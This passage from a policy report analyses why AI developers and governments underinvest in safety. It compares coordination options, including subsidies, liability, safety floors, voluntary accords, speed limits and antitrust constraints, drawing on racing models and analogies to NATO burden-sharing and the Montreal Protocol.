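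The study shows that identical rules can produce different amounts of safety when different supervisors enforce them. The same could happen with the parts of the AI Act that 27 national authorities will enforce. If a country's largest AI company employs thousands of people, the national authority may treat it as state supervisors treated their local banks. The study doesn't test whether states were competing with one another, though.

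The pollution studies may be too reassuring about AI. Much air and water pollution harms people near its source, so a state's voters gain from strict enforcement. If a frontier model caused a disaster, most victims would live outside the state. State AI laws also lack the federal minimum that pollution rules have. On the other hand, a factory can escape a state's pollution rules by moving, while a developer has to give up the state's customers to escape a law like New York's.

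### Countries and companies that play for advantage

Countries also compete over rules. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, used similar reasoning against state laws in March 2026, saying that 50 different sets of rules would endanger America's lead. If every country reasons this way, they all give up some safety without gaining a lasting advantage.

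Abiri disputes three assumptions behind the belief. The first is that a lead will last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that permanently cut its safeguards would have gained only a brief advantage. The second is that regulation slows companies down. Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty, and cites a review of environmental rules that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that a faster country is safer. Abiri argues that the country's adversaries soon gain the same dangerous abilities.

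The argument about the lead is the weakest of the three if a short lead can decide the race, as in the more decisive version of the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues. A gap in test scores doesn't show how much a few months' lead would matter at the critical moment. Rapid spread also weakens the case for national rules against misuse, as it weakens the case for spending on weight security. Abiri's evidence is more convincing for rules against accidents, which protect a country's own people even if no other country adopts them.

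Governments also put pressure on one another. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the EU fined Google €890 million under a digital law other than the AI Act, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". A member state that depends heavily on trade with America might enforce the AI Act less strictly after such a threat, which is one more reason to have the Commission, rather than member states, impose the largest fines.

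Companies can turn this competition to their own benefit. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold argue in *AI regulation* (2025) that companies act strategically and sometimes try to capture regulators. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned law. A company can also support regulation strategically. In 2025 OpenAI warned California about the costs of fragmented rules, but by August 2026 it was asking the state to strengthen SB 53. It now favours what it calls "reverse federalism", in which compatible state laws become the basis for a national standard, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026). OpenAI's new position may reflect what it learned from the Hugging Face break-in, but would also give it influence over the text that other states and Congress copy.

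Lancieri describes a trade-off between *fragmentation*, in which companies face different rules in every country, and *regulatory arbitrage*, in which they choose the country whose rules suit them best. Suppose five countries each require a $2 million test of a model that would otherwise cause $40 million of expected harm. The careful countries' tests prevent 80% of the harm and the weakest country's test prevents half.

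- If every country insists on its own test, testing costs $10 million and $8 million of harm remains, for a total of $18 million.
- If each country accepts any other's test, the developer can choose the weakest one. Testing costs $2 million, but $20 million of harm remains, for a total of $22 million.
- If countries accept only the careful tests, one test is enough and the total is $10 million.

Accepting one another's tests therefore saves money only among countries with similar standards. Lancieri expects some countries to form such clubs and harmonise their rules, but expects national interests to limit these efforts. A country that hopes to attract developers with an easy test has little reason to join.

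## Choosing a way to coordinate

A company can slow down without anyone's permission, while a worldwide limit on speed would need the consent of rival governments. Options that need more agreement can do more to reduce racing, but they take longer to arrange and more people can block them. The right choice also depends on why the parties spend too little on safety.

### One company holds back

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, whatever its rivals did, to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, check its training processes and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises both promises but says the evaluators haven't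 received all the access they were led to expect, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei hopes that such examples start a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. He is not a neutral witness to this effect. It could work for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply, but slowing down is much more expensive to copy.

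Gan calculates what happens when one of three racing laboratories cuts the computing power it uses for capability research and the other two respond in their own interests. The probability of catastrophe starts at 75%.

| Share of computing power for capability research | Catastrophe if one laboratory adopts it | Catastrophe if all three adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 65% | 40% |
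| 0.06% | 57% | 6% |

Even the most drastic restraint by one laboratory achieves only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of that benefit comes from the slow laboratory itself, which causes a third of the hazard. Removing nearly all of that third would lower the probability to about 61% if the rivals changed nothing. The rest comes from the rivals cutting their research share from 50% to 35%. But few boards would accept such restraint, because the slow laboratory arrives about four years after its rivals and its chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1%.

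Rivals don't always slow down when one laboratory cuts back. With three laboratories, a small cut by one makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times as much as the rest of a company. If the prize is worth less, they speed up.

### Subsidies and the price of computing power

A government or a cloud provider can act alone by changing what developers pay for computing power. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a developer divides its computing power between performance, *p*, and safety, *s*:

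*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*  and  *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* / *p*^*θ*

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of computing power it uses for performance and for safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive it is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The most important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

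If a developer doubles both amounts of computing power, its safety is multiplied by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). When *α* and *β* are both 0.5, safety rises by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 and falls by 16% if *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many sets of numbers and found that, when developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. They did not prove this in general. In the example, the threshold is 1, so a tax on chips would reduce the risk when *θ* is 1.5 and increase it when *θ* is 0.5.

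Nobody has measured *θ* for the dangers that matter most. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful, which suggests that *θ* is low. But results on refusing rude requests may be a poor guide to how hard it is to control a system more capable than its testers.

Subsidizing one developer makes disaster very unlikely if the subsidy is large enough to put its rivals out of contention, because the winner can then be careful without losing its lead. But a modest subsidy can make disaster more likely, especially if it goes to the laggard. In the earlier example from the standard racing model, cheap chips that helped the laggard close half the gap would raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

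Jensen and colleagues find that a modest subsidy should go to the more productive developer when *θ* is moderately high, but that it is better to subsidise nobody when *θ* is very high. If *θ* is low and any developer could cause a disaster, the subsidy should go to the less productive developer, because neither has much reason to cut corners and a wider gap between them would give the less productive one a reason to do so.

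Subsidising the more cautious developer can also backfire, because its reckless rival may respond by cutting safety further. If the reckless developer got the money instead, the cautious one would respond with a smaller cut. If only the winner could cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is reliably the better choice when its rival believes safety takes almost no effort.

All these subsidies buy computing power that developers can use for anything. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the same work, suggests that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better. The grant to a careless developer in the earlier example did so much good because it paid only for safety. The same money spent on general-purpose chips might have made the race closer.

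### A cautious public developer

A government could also enter the race with its own developer that spends nearly everything on safety. In the invented race between two firms with resources of 50 each, each firm spends 23.2% on speed, and the chance of disaster is also 23.2%. If a public developer joined with resources of 50 and spent only 5% of them on speed, it would have about a 10% chance of winning, and the overall chance of disaster would fall to 21.6%. With resources of 200, it would win 30% of the time, and the chance of disaster would fall to 18.2%.

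The larger public developer has four times the resources of a private firm but still loses most of the time, because it is slow. It also makes the private firms slightly less careful, since they are less likely to win a prize worth protecting, and they now spend 23.8% on speed. With five private firms, the same public developer lowers the risk only from 27.3% to 24.4%.

These figures assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. If any developer could cause one, a new developer would add its own risk. A government might also rush its public developer, particularly if it wanted the technology for its armed forces, and that developer would then be another competitor in the race.

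### Voluntary accords

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, have an internal team confirm that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

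The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a standard method of testing. For now, each company can choose its own, but the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

Gan points out that the accord also leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. In the model, a laboratory that signs it still gains as much from arriving early as it did before, so the race would continue. The audits could still lower the risk by making safety work better or more plentiful.

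The chemical industry has a longer record of voluntary promises. After a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care, which at first had no outside checks or penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members had fewer accidents. One likely reason for the difference is that an accident damages a company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

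An accord can therefore work when each party wants to be careful if the others are, as the two airlines did with baggage screening. It works poorly when a party gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs.

### Liability

Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't require them to agree with one another, and courts already hold the makers of many products liable in this way. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI safety laws. Amodei also thinks liability isn't enough by itself.

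Evidence from other industries supports both points. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that manufacturers facing higher liability costs did more research on their products, but that research fell when those costs became very high. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that small firms multiplied in industries where workers faced diseases that appear only after many years. A small firm can go bankrupt before it has paid its victims, so large companies have a reason to leave dangerous work to small ones.

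Liability works for harms such as deleted files and bad legal advice, where the victim can show what happened and the company can pay. But a catastrophe can cost far more than even the largest company is worth, and after the worst disasters there may be no court to sue in.

### Safety floors

A government can instead set a minimum level of safety, but one in the wrong place can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for customers. The developer brings the system to a safety level *b* at a cost of *b*². The specialist raises it to a final level *f* at a cost of (*f* − *b*)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and revenue equals *f*. The table assumes that the two firms split the revenue equally.

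| Minimum safety level | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer does half the safety work because a safer product earns it more. If the law requires the specialist to reach a minimum safety level of 0.49 regardless of what the developer does, the developer can do nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The product ends up slightly less safe, and the developer earns more. A lower minimum reduces safety further, and one just above 0.375 leaves the product about a quarter less safe than it would be without a rule. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep doing half the work.

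Laufer and colleagues prove that in this model, if both firms get part of the revenue, there is always some weak minimum for the specialist that makes the product less safe. A strong minimum for the specialist alone makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with no profit. Minimums for both firms double the safety level and raise both firms' profits. The firms can't achieve this just by promising, because once the developer has done its share, the specialist gains by doing less than it promised. A company that asks for regulation may therefore want a binding commitment from its business partners rather than protection from competitors.

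In the model, customers can see safety and will pay for it, and there are no rival developers. It applies best to everyday faults, and to the company whose two product units both rely on one base model. If regulators inspect only the chatbot and the coding agent, whoever runs the base model has a reason to leave the safety work to the product units.

### A required safety share

A minimum can also apply to spending. In Gan's model, if the race continues, the probability of catastrophe is 67.5% with a required safety share of 10% and 53.6% with the 25% share mentioned earlier.

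The reduction is modest partly because laboratories race harder when each step is less dangerous. They raise the share of computing power they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, the most that the safety requirement allows. Gan's figures imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if they had stayed at 50%. Laboratories also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, so a 25% improvement in productivity lowers the risk only to 66%, rather than the 63% it would reach at the old speed.

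This model leaves out one advantage of a required share, which is that it stops firms from moving money from safety to speed as rivals arrive, if they would otherwise do so. But it also gives firms a reason to relabel ordinary work as safety work, as with the company that could report either 3% or 15%, so it needs a definition of safety spending that someone outside the company enforces.

### Fewer competitors or shared discoveries

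Mergers would weaken the race directly. With only one laboratory, Gan's hurdle for accepting another month of delay falls from 8.3% to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, because the laboratory has no rivals to beat or whose losses it could ignore.

Merging the laboratories would have large drawbacks. A monopolist would have great power over customers and governments, and one laboratory would try fewer approaches to safety research than several would. English hospitals with fixed prices became safer when they had more competitors. A merger of American companies would also do nothing about a Chinese rival. American policy favors having several laboratories. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) quotes a White House economic adviser who said the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs".

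Gan finds that if all laboratories published their capability discoveries immediately, they would slow down as much as if they had merged. None could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each laboratory's research would also push everyone forward, so each would take into account all the danger it created. Real laboratories would be tempted to publish late or keep their best ideas secret, and either would bring back part of the race. The model also leaves out the help that publication would give foreign rivals and criminals.

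### A common limit on speed

Gan's common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 5.8% without laboratories merging or publishing their discoveries, but it stretches the takeoff period to almost six years, which few governments would accept. If the delay can't exceed 12 months, the best common rule leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe. That is still lower than the 53.6% that results from making every laboratory use a quarter of its computing power for safety.

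In his September essay, Amodei asks for something closer to the shorter delay. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time on alignment. His plan starts with the outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Last, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Elon Musk's version was weaker. He thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop accidents inside a laboratory, such as the one that led to the break-in at Hugging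 Face.

Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists possible limits on the computing power used for training, the kinds of training runs a company may carry out, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into computer systems unaided at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued. In November Amodei went further and proposed that legislation include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

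In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to voluntarily stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists appear to have complied until the following February, when participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. But the first company built on the technique didn't open until 1976, so nobody was yet giving up a large commercial opportunity.

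Each AI developer would gain by speeding up secretly while the others kept to the limit. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress. Amodei therefore relies on the evaluators to check any later agreement, so the gaps in their access are a serious weakness.

Governments are also reluctant. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants to keep China behind by limiting chip exports and better protecting models from theft. Keeping China behind makes a slowdown safer for American companies but gives China less reason to join. The American and Chinese governments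 have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### Whether limits protect the leaders

Some critics think the largest companies want limits to keep smaller ones out. Mills (2026) reports this objection in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Amodei gives the critics some support in his own essay, where he writes that coordination would let developers take more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

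Whether the critics are right depends on what the limit covers. If every company may put only the same small share of its computing power into capability research, the company with the most computing power keeps its lead. If companies must stop at a given level of ability until they pass a test, the leader has to wait while the others catch up. Fixed costs also favor large companies. A $20 million audit takes 0.2% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $10 billion, but 20% if it is $100 million. A rule that applies only to the most powerful models, with audit fees that rise with revenue, would protect the leaders much less.

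The leading companies would profit from a limit, but that isn't a strong argument against it. Gan's common rule maximises the laboratories' joint value and still removes most of the danger. But Gan leaves out what customers lose by waiting years for better products, which a government would have to weigh.

### What antitrust law allows

American companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explain that courts treat some agreements, including bare agreements to produce less, as illegal *per se*, whatever their purpose. Courts judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Courts might treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to limit output, in which case its safety purpose probably wouldn't justify it. A pact to fund safety research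 jointly, with each company still setting its own timetable, would be much easier to defend.

Companies that coordinate on safety risk being sued. Hetzscholdt (2026) reports in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* that, six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company over an alleged pact to slow development. Companies also have little official guidance. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026.

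Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, but says lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies still worry that it would strengthen the largest developers. Mills describes a bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect only sharing information about threats.

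Antitrust officials of both parties doubt that safety work needs an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. That statement is a good template for sharing incident alerts and test methods, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on when to release a model or how fast to train the next one.

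The officials are probably right about most of the options. A company needs no exemption to slow down alone, share a warning or hire an auditor. An agreement among companies on speed may need one. The safest legal route is for Congress to set the limit itself, since companies would then be obeying a law instead of a pact among competitors. Someone other than the companies would also decide how strict the limit should be.

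### What NATO's members paid

Governments that want to share the cost of safety can learn from military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser treated NATO's deterrence of an attack as a public good for its members. They predicted that large countries would pay more than their share, because they gain more from each extra dollar of defence and small countries can then rely on their spending. In 1964, as the theory predicted, members with larger economies tended to spend a larger fraction of their income on defence. Similarly, in the earlier example, the jurisdiction that bears 60% of the loss from an AI disaster pays for all the prevention.

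The pattern later faded. Todd Sandler and John Forbes, in *Burden Sharing, Strategy, and the Design of NATO* (1980), linked this to a change in NATO's strategy, which came to rely less on American nuclear weapons, which protected everyone, and more on conventional forces, which mainly protect the country where they are based. Similarly, countries will probably pay for inspectors who protect their own hospitals, but may leave research on base models to the largest country.

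Olson and Zeckhauser suggested that alliance members share the cost of each *additional* unit of defence. NATO mostly relied on pledges instead. In 2014 its members agreed that those spending less than 2% of GDP on defence would aim to move towards that level within a decade. Three members met the guideline that year, and fewer than ten did in 2021. In 2024 NATO estimated that 23 of its 32 members would meet it that year.

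Most of that change followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so the pledge explains little of it. Spending by the European members and Canada did rise before the invasion, from about 1.4% of their combined GDP in 2014 to about 1.7% in 2021. But Russia had seized Crimea in 2014, which gave these countries a reason to spend more even without a pledge.

NATO has a common definition of defence spending and publishes every member's figures, while AI safety has neither. Even so, members can stretch what counts as defence. In 2025 they set a target of 5% of GDP by 2035, of which up to 1.5 points can go to related items such as infrastructure, and Italian politicians soon suggested counting a bridge to Sicily.

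### Paying the countries that can't afford it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, dealt with a different problem. Poorer countries had less money to replace the chemicals that damage the layer, and some saw little reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund. Richer countries pay into it on a scale based on their United Nations contributions, and it covers poorer countries' agreed *incremental costs*, meaning only the extra cost of complying. Richer and poorer countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund. China and India joined the protocol after the 1990 agreement.

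The protocol also restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out. It therefore combined a payment for joining with a penalty for refusing, whereas NATO's pledge had neither.

A similar fund would suit AI risks that depend on the weakest link. In the earlier example with two ministers, the small country will spend at most $10.4 billion on protection, although the two countries together would do best if each spent $13.2 billion. Spending that much would cost the small country an extra $2.8 billion and reduce its expected losses by only $2.1 billion. The large country would gain $2.6 billion after paying for its own increase, so it could give the small country $1 billion towards the extra cost and both would be better off. The payment would have to be conditional on the small country spending $13.2 billion, because otherwise it would still stop at $10.4 billion.

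The protocol also shows why funders should check results as well as accounts. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby traced much of the increase to eastern China, even though China had received money from the fund to shut down its production. Emissions fell after air samples exposed the problem. AI has no equivalent of an air sample, so a fund would need inspectors who can test systems directly.

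### Checking that the money is additional

Suppose a developer spends $10 million a year on safety and a government gives it another $5 million. The developer can cut its own spending to $5 million and be no safer than before, even though an auditor can trace every government dollar to a safety project. To find out whether the grant increased safety spending, the auditor has to look at the whole budget and estimate what the developer would have spent without the grant.

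Evidence on this kind of crowding out is mixed. *The Flypaper Effect* (Hines and Thaler, 1995) reviewed grants to local governments and found that a large part of the money usually stayed where the donor had put it. Later studies that dealt better with cause and effect found more crowding out. *Endogenous Federal Grants and Crowd-out of State Government Spending* (Knight, 2002) found that American states cut their own highway spending by nearly the full amount of their federal highway grants.

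A grant's effect on total spending can also change over time. Nora Gordon's *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (2004) studied federal money for schools with poor pupils. Spending at first rose by about the full amount of the grant, but within three years local governments had offset most of it, which a check after one year would have missed.

Companies and charities can both respond to government grants by putting in or raising less money themselves. Scott Wallsten (2000) found that American grants to small technology firms replaced the firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne (2011) found that each dollar of government grants to charities reduced their other income by about 75 cents, mostly because the charities did less fundraising. A funder of a nonprofit safety laboratory should therefore ask about the laboratory's fundraising plans as well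 as its spending.

A *maintenance-of-effort* rule is meant to prevent this by requiring recipients to keep up their own spending. To receive the $5 million, the developer would have to keep spending $10 million of its own. But if its business is doubling every year and it would have spent $20 million next year anyway, it can spend $15 million of its own, add the grant and comply, with total safety spending no higher than it would have been without the grant. In a fast-growing industry, the rule should require the developer to spend a minimum share of its own resources on safety, here 10%, as well as a minimum amount.

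American welfare policy shows how such a rule can weaken. Since 1996, states that receive federal welfare grants have had to spend at least 75% or 80% of what they spent in 1994. The required amount doesn't rise with inflation, so it buys less every year, and some states have counted spending by charities towards it. The federal school grants that Gordon studied also came with rules against replacing local money, but local governments replaced it anyway. If the baseline is last year's spending, a recipient that raises its budget once also has to keep it high. Averaging over several years reduces that problem.

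Who pays the auditor also matters. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their work. The auditors became much more honest, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the White House accord, companies choose their own auditors. Switching to random assignment and a shared fund would cost little and wouldn't require limiting the speed of AI development.

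For AI safety, a funder could combine these checks. The recipient would report its safety spending for the three years before the grant, using a fixed definition, and publish both the amount and the share every year afterwards. An auditor not chosen by the recipient would compare the change with that of similar developers that received no grant, and also test the products. The funder would pay the last part of the grant only after the third year.

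### Matching the option to the cause

| Why a party spends too little | Option that fits | Who has to agree | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much of the benefit goes to others | Matching grants, or sharing the cost of each additional dollar | The funder and the recipient | Whether the recipient cuts its own spending |
| It expects others to be careless | An accord with outside checks, or a small subsidy to one party | The parties involved | Whether each can see what the others do |
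| Its accidents hurt outsiders who can sue | Liability | One government | Whether the company could pay the damages |
| It leaves the work to a business partner | Safety floors for both the base model and the products | One government | Whether the base model's own safety falls |
| It is the weakest link and can't afford more | A fund that covers extra costs, with a penalty for staying out | Several governments | Test results as well as accounts |
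| New rivals lead it to move a fixed budget from safety to speed | A required safety share | One government for domestic rivals, several for foreign ones | Relabelled work and faster development |
| It fears losing the prize if it takes more time | A common limit on speed | Every serious competitor, or the governments over them | Secret training runs |
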